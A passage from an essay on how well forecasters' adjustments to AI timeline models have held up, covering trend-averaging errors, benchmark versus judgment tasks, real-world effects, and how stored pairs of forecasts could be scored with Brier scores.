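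Todd explains some of these errors as a kind of input shading. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Averaging the trends was defensible given what people knew, just as Cotra's caution about algorithms had been. But someone who shades towards the slower trend should stop once a few measurements have matched the faster one. Todd did so by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved.

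Another discount failed in mathematics. Todd suspected that AI might be much better at hard problems with known answers than at finding new ideas, and gave it a 7% chance of solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

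Todd does endorse one discount in the other direction. When AI company leaders predicted that something would happen within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well. That range is wide, from no delay to a tripling of the wait, and it applies to optimistic public statements. It doesn't justify tripling the wait forecast by a model whose author has already tried to be cautious.

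One exercise replaced the modellers' inputs to a compute-based timeline model with superforecasters' cautious estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. Measured from the tournament in 2022, the median wait grew from 14 years to 43. If the computation required stayed the same, the later date would mean effective compute growing about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale.

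Progress since then has mostly contradicted such slow growth. Epoch AI's later measurements put growth in effective compute at about 12x a year, and a third of that rate on a logarithmic scale would be only about 2.3x. AI companies' revenue, which helps pay for more computation, has also exceeded superforecasters' expectations. The size of the largest training run is less clear. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project was very uncertain, but its best guess was that no run had been substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. The superforecasters may therefore have been more accurate about the largest runs than about growth in general. This evidence doesn't test the model's estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, and if that estimate is wrong, 2065 could still be the more accurate date.

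### Errors about tests and errors about effects

A discount can be wrong about AI's test scores but still be right about its performance elsewhere. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work, so accurate score predictions are consistent with their view. Epoch AI identifies how much benchmarks reveal as a central disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Skill at one-year forecasts is also a poor guide to the quality of a thirty-year model, since Cotra came third of the 421 people in the survey although her 2020 model had assumed far too little algorithmic progress.

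Even in tests, AI models have done worse on tasks that require judgment than on tasks with easily checked answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two judgment tasks from METR's November study. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train AI intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

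Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates how much AI time horizons differ between kinds of software engineering (SWE) task. Its author had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. The unexpected factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, which is a delay of four to six months at the same rate. A forecaster who assumed the same one-year delay for all three kinds of task would have been too pessimistic about the easily checked ones and much closer on ordinary company work.

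Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have a mixed record. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The survey respondents greatly overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue by half. Change seems to be slow when it depends on many people and institutions changing what they do, whereas a company can start paying for a useful coding tool within weeks.

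Politics may be even harder to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then turn into agents, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. A good record on capabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person can estimate delays from regulation or war, which make up most of the 22 months that FutureSearch added.

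These results suggest that the discount should depend on the milestone. Automated coding relies heavily on work that a computer can check, and forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on such work. Matching top experts at every cognitive task requires judgment in fields where feedback is slow. Tadepalli points out that METR's report on Anthropic covers only AI research, so it can't show how long AI will take to master everything else. In January 2026 Lifland made the opposite adjustments, putting automated coding later than his model's date and expert-level AI earlier. His reasons for expecting expert-level AI earlier remain untested because AI has not yet automated coding.

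### Pairs of forecasts stored in advance

None of this evidence properly tests an output adjustment. Most of the people in Epoch AI's and Todd's comparisons had no model whose forecast they could change, so nobody can tell whether a bad forecast came from a bad adjustment or a bad starting point. The AI Futures forecasters published both their model's forecasts and their adjusted ones, but only for milestones that haven't arrived. Their model's forecast for the speed-up in November 2026 came close to a fair test, since it was on record before METR's estimate. But the group adjusted only its milestone dates, so it had no adjusted forecast of the speed-up to compare with the model's.

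A proper test would need both the original and the adjusted forecasts for quantities that researchers can measure within a year, such as time horizons, revenue, the speed-up from AI and performance on tasks that require judgment. The forecasters would save the model's code and parameters, the adjusted distribution, the reason for the change and any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. They would also name the measurement that will settle each forecast, to prevent later arguments about which line on a graph counts. An adjustment for a data shortage should change only the forecasts that depend on data.

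Even then, small adjustments would take a long time to evaluate. Suppose a model gives many events a 70% chance, the forecaster lowers each to 60%, and 60% is correct. Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The adjustment improves the score by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the difference between the two versions' scores varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next. Distinguishing the improvement from luck would take nearly 400 independent questions, and several benchmarks measured in the same month are far from independent. Pooling many forecasters' adjustments would help only if they didn't all adjust for the same reason. Larger adjustments would need fewer questions. If the forecaster lowered 70% to 40% and 40% was correct, about 40 would be enough.
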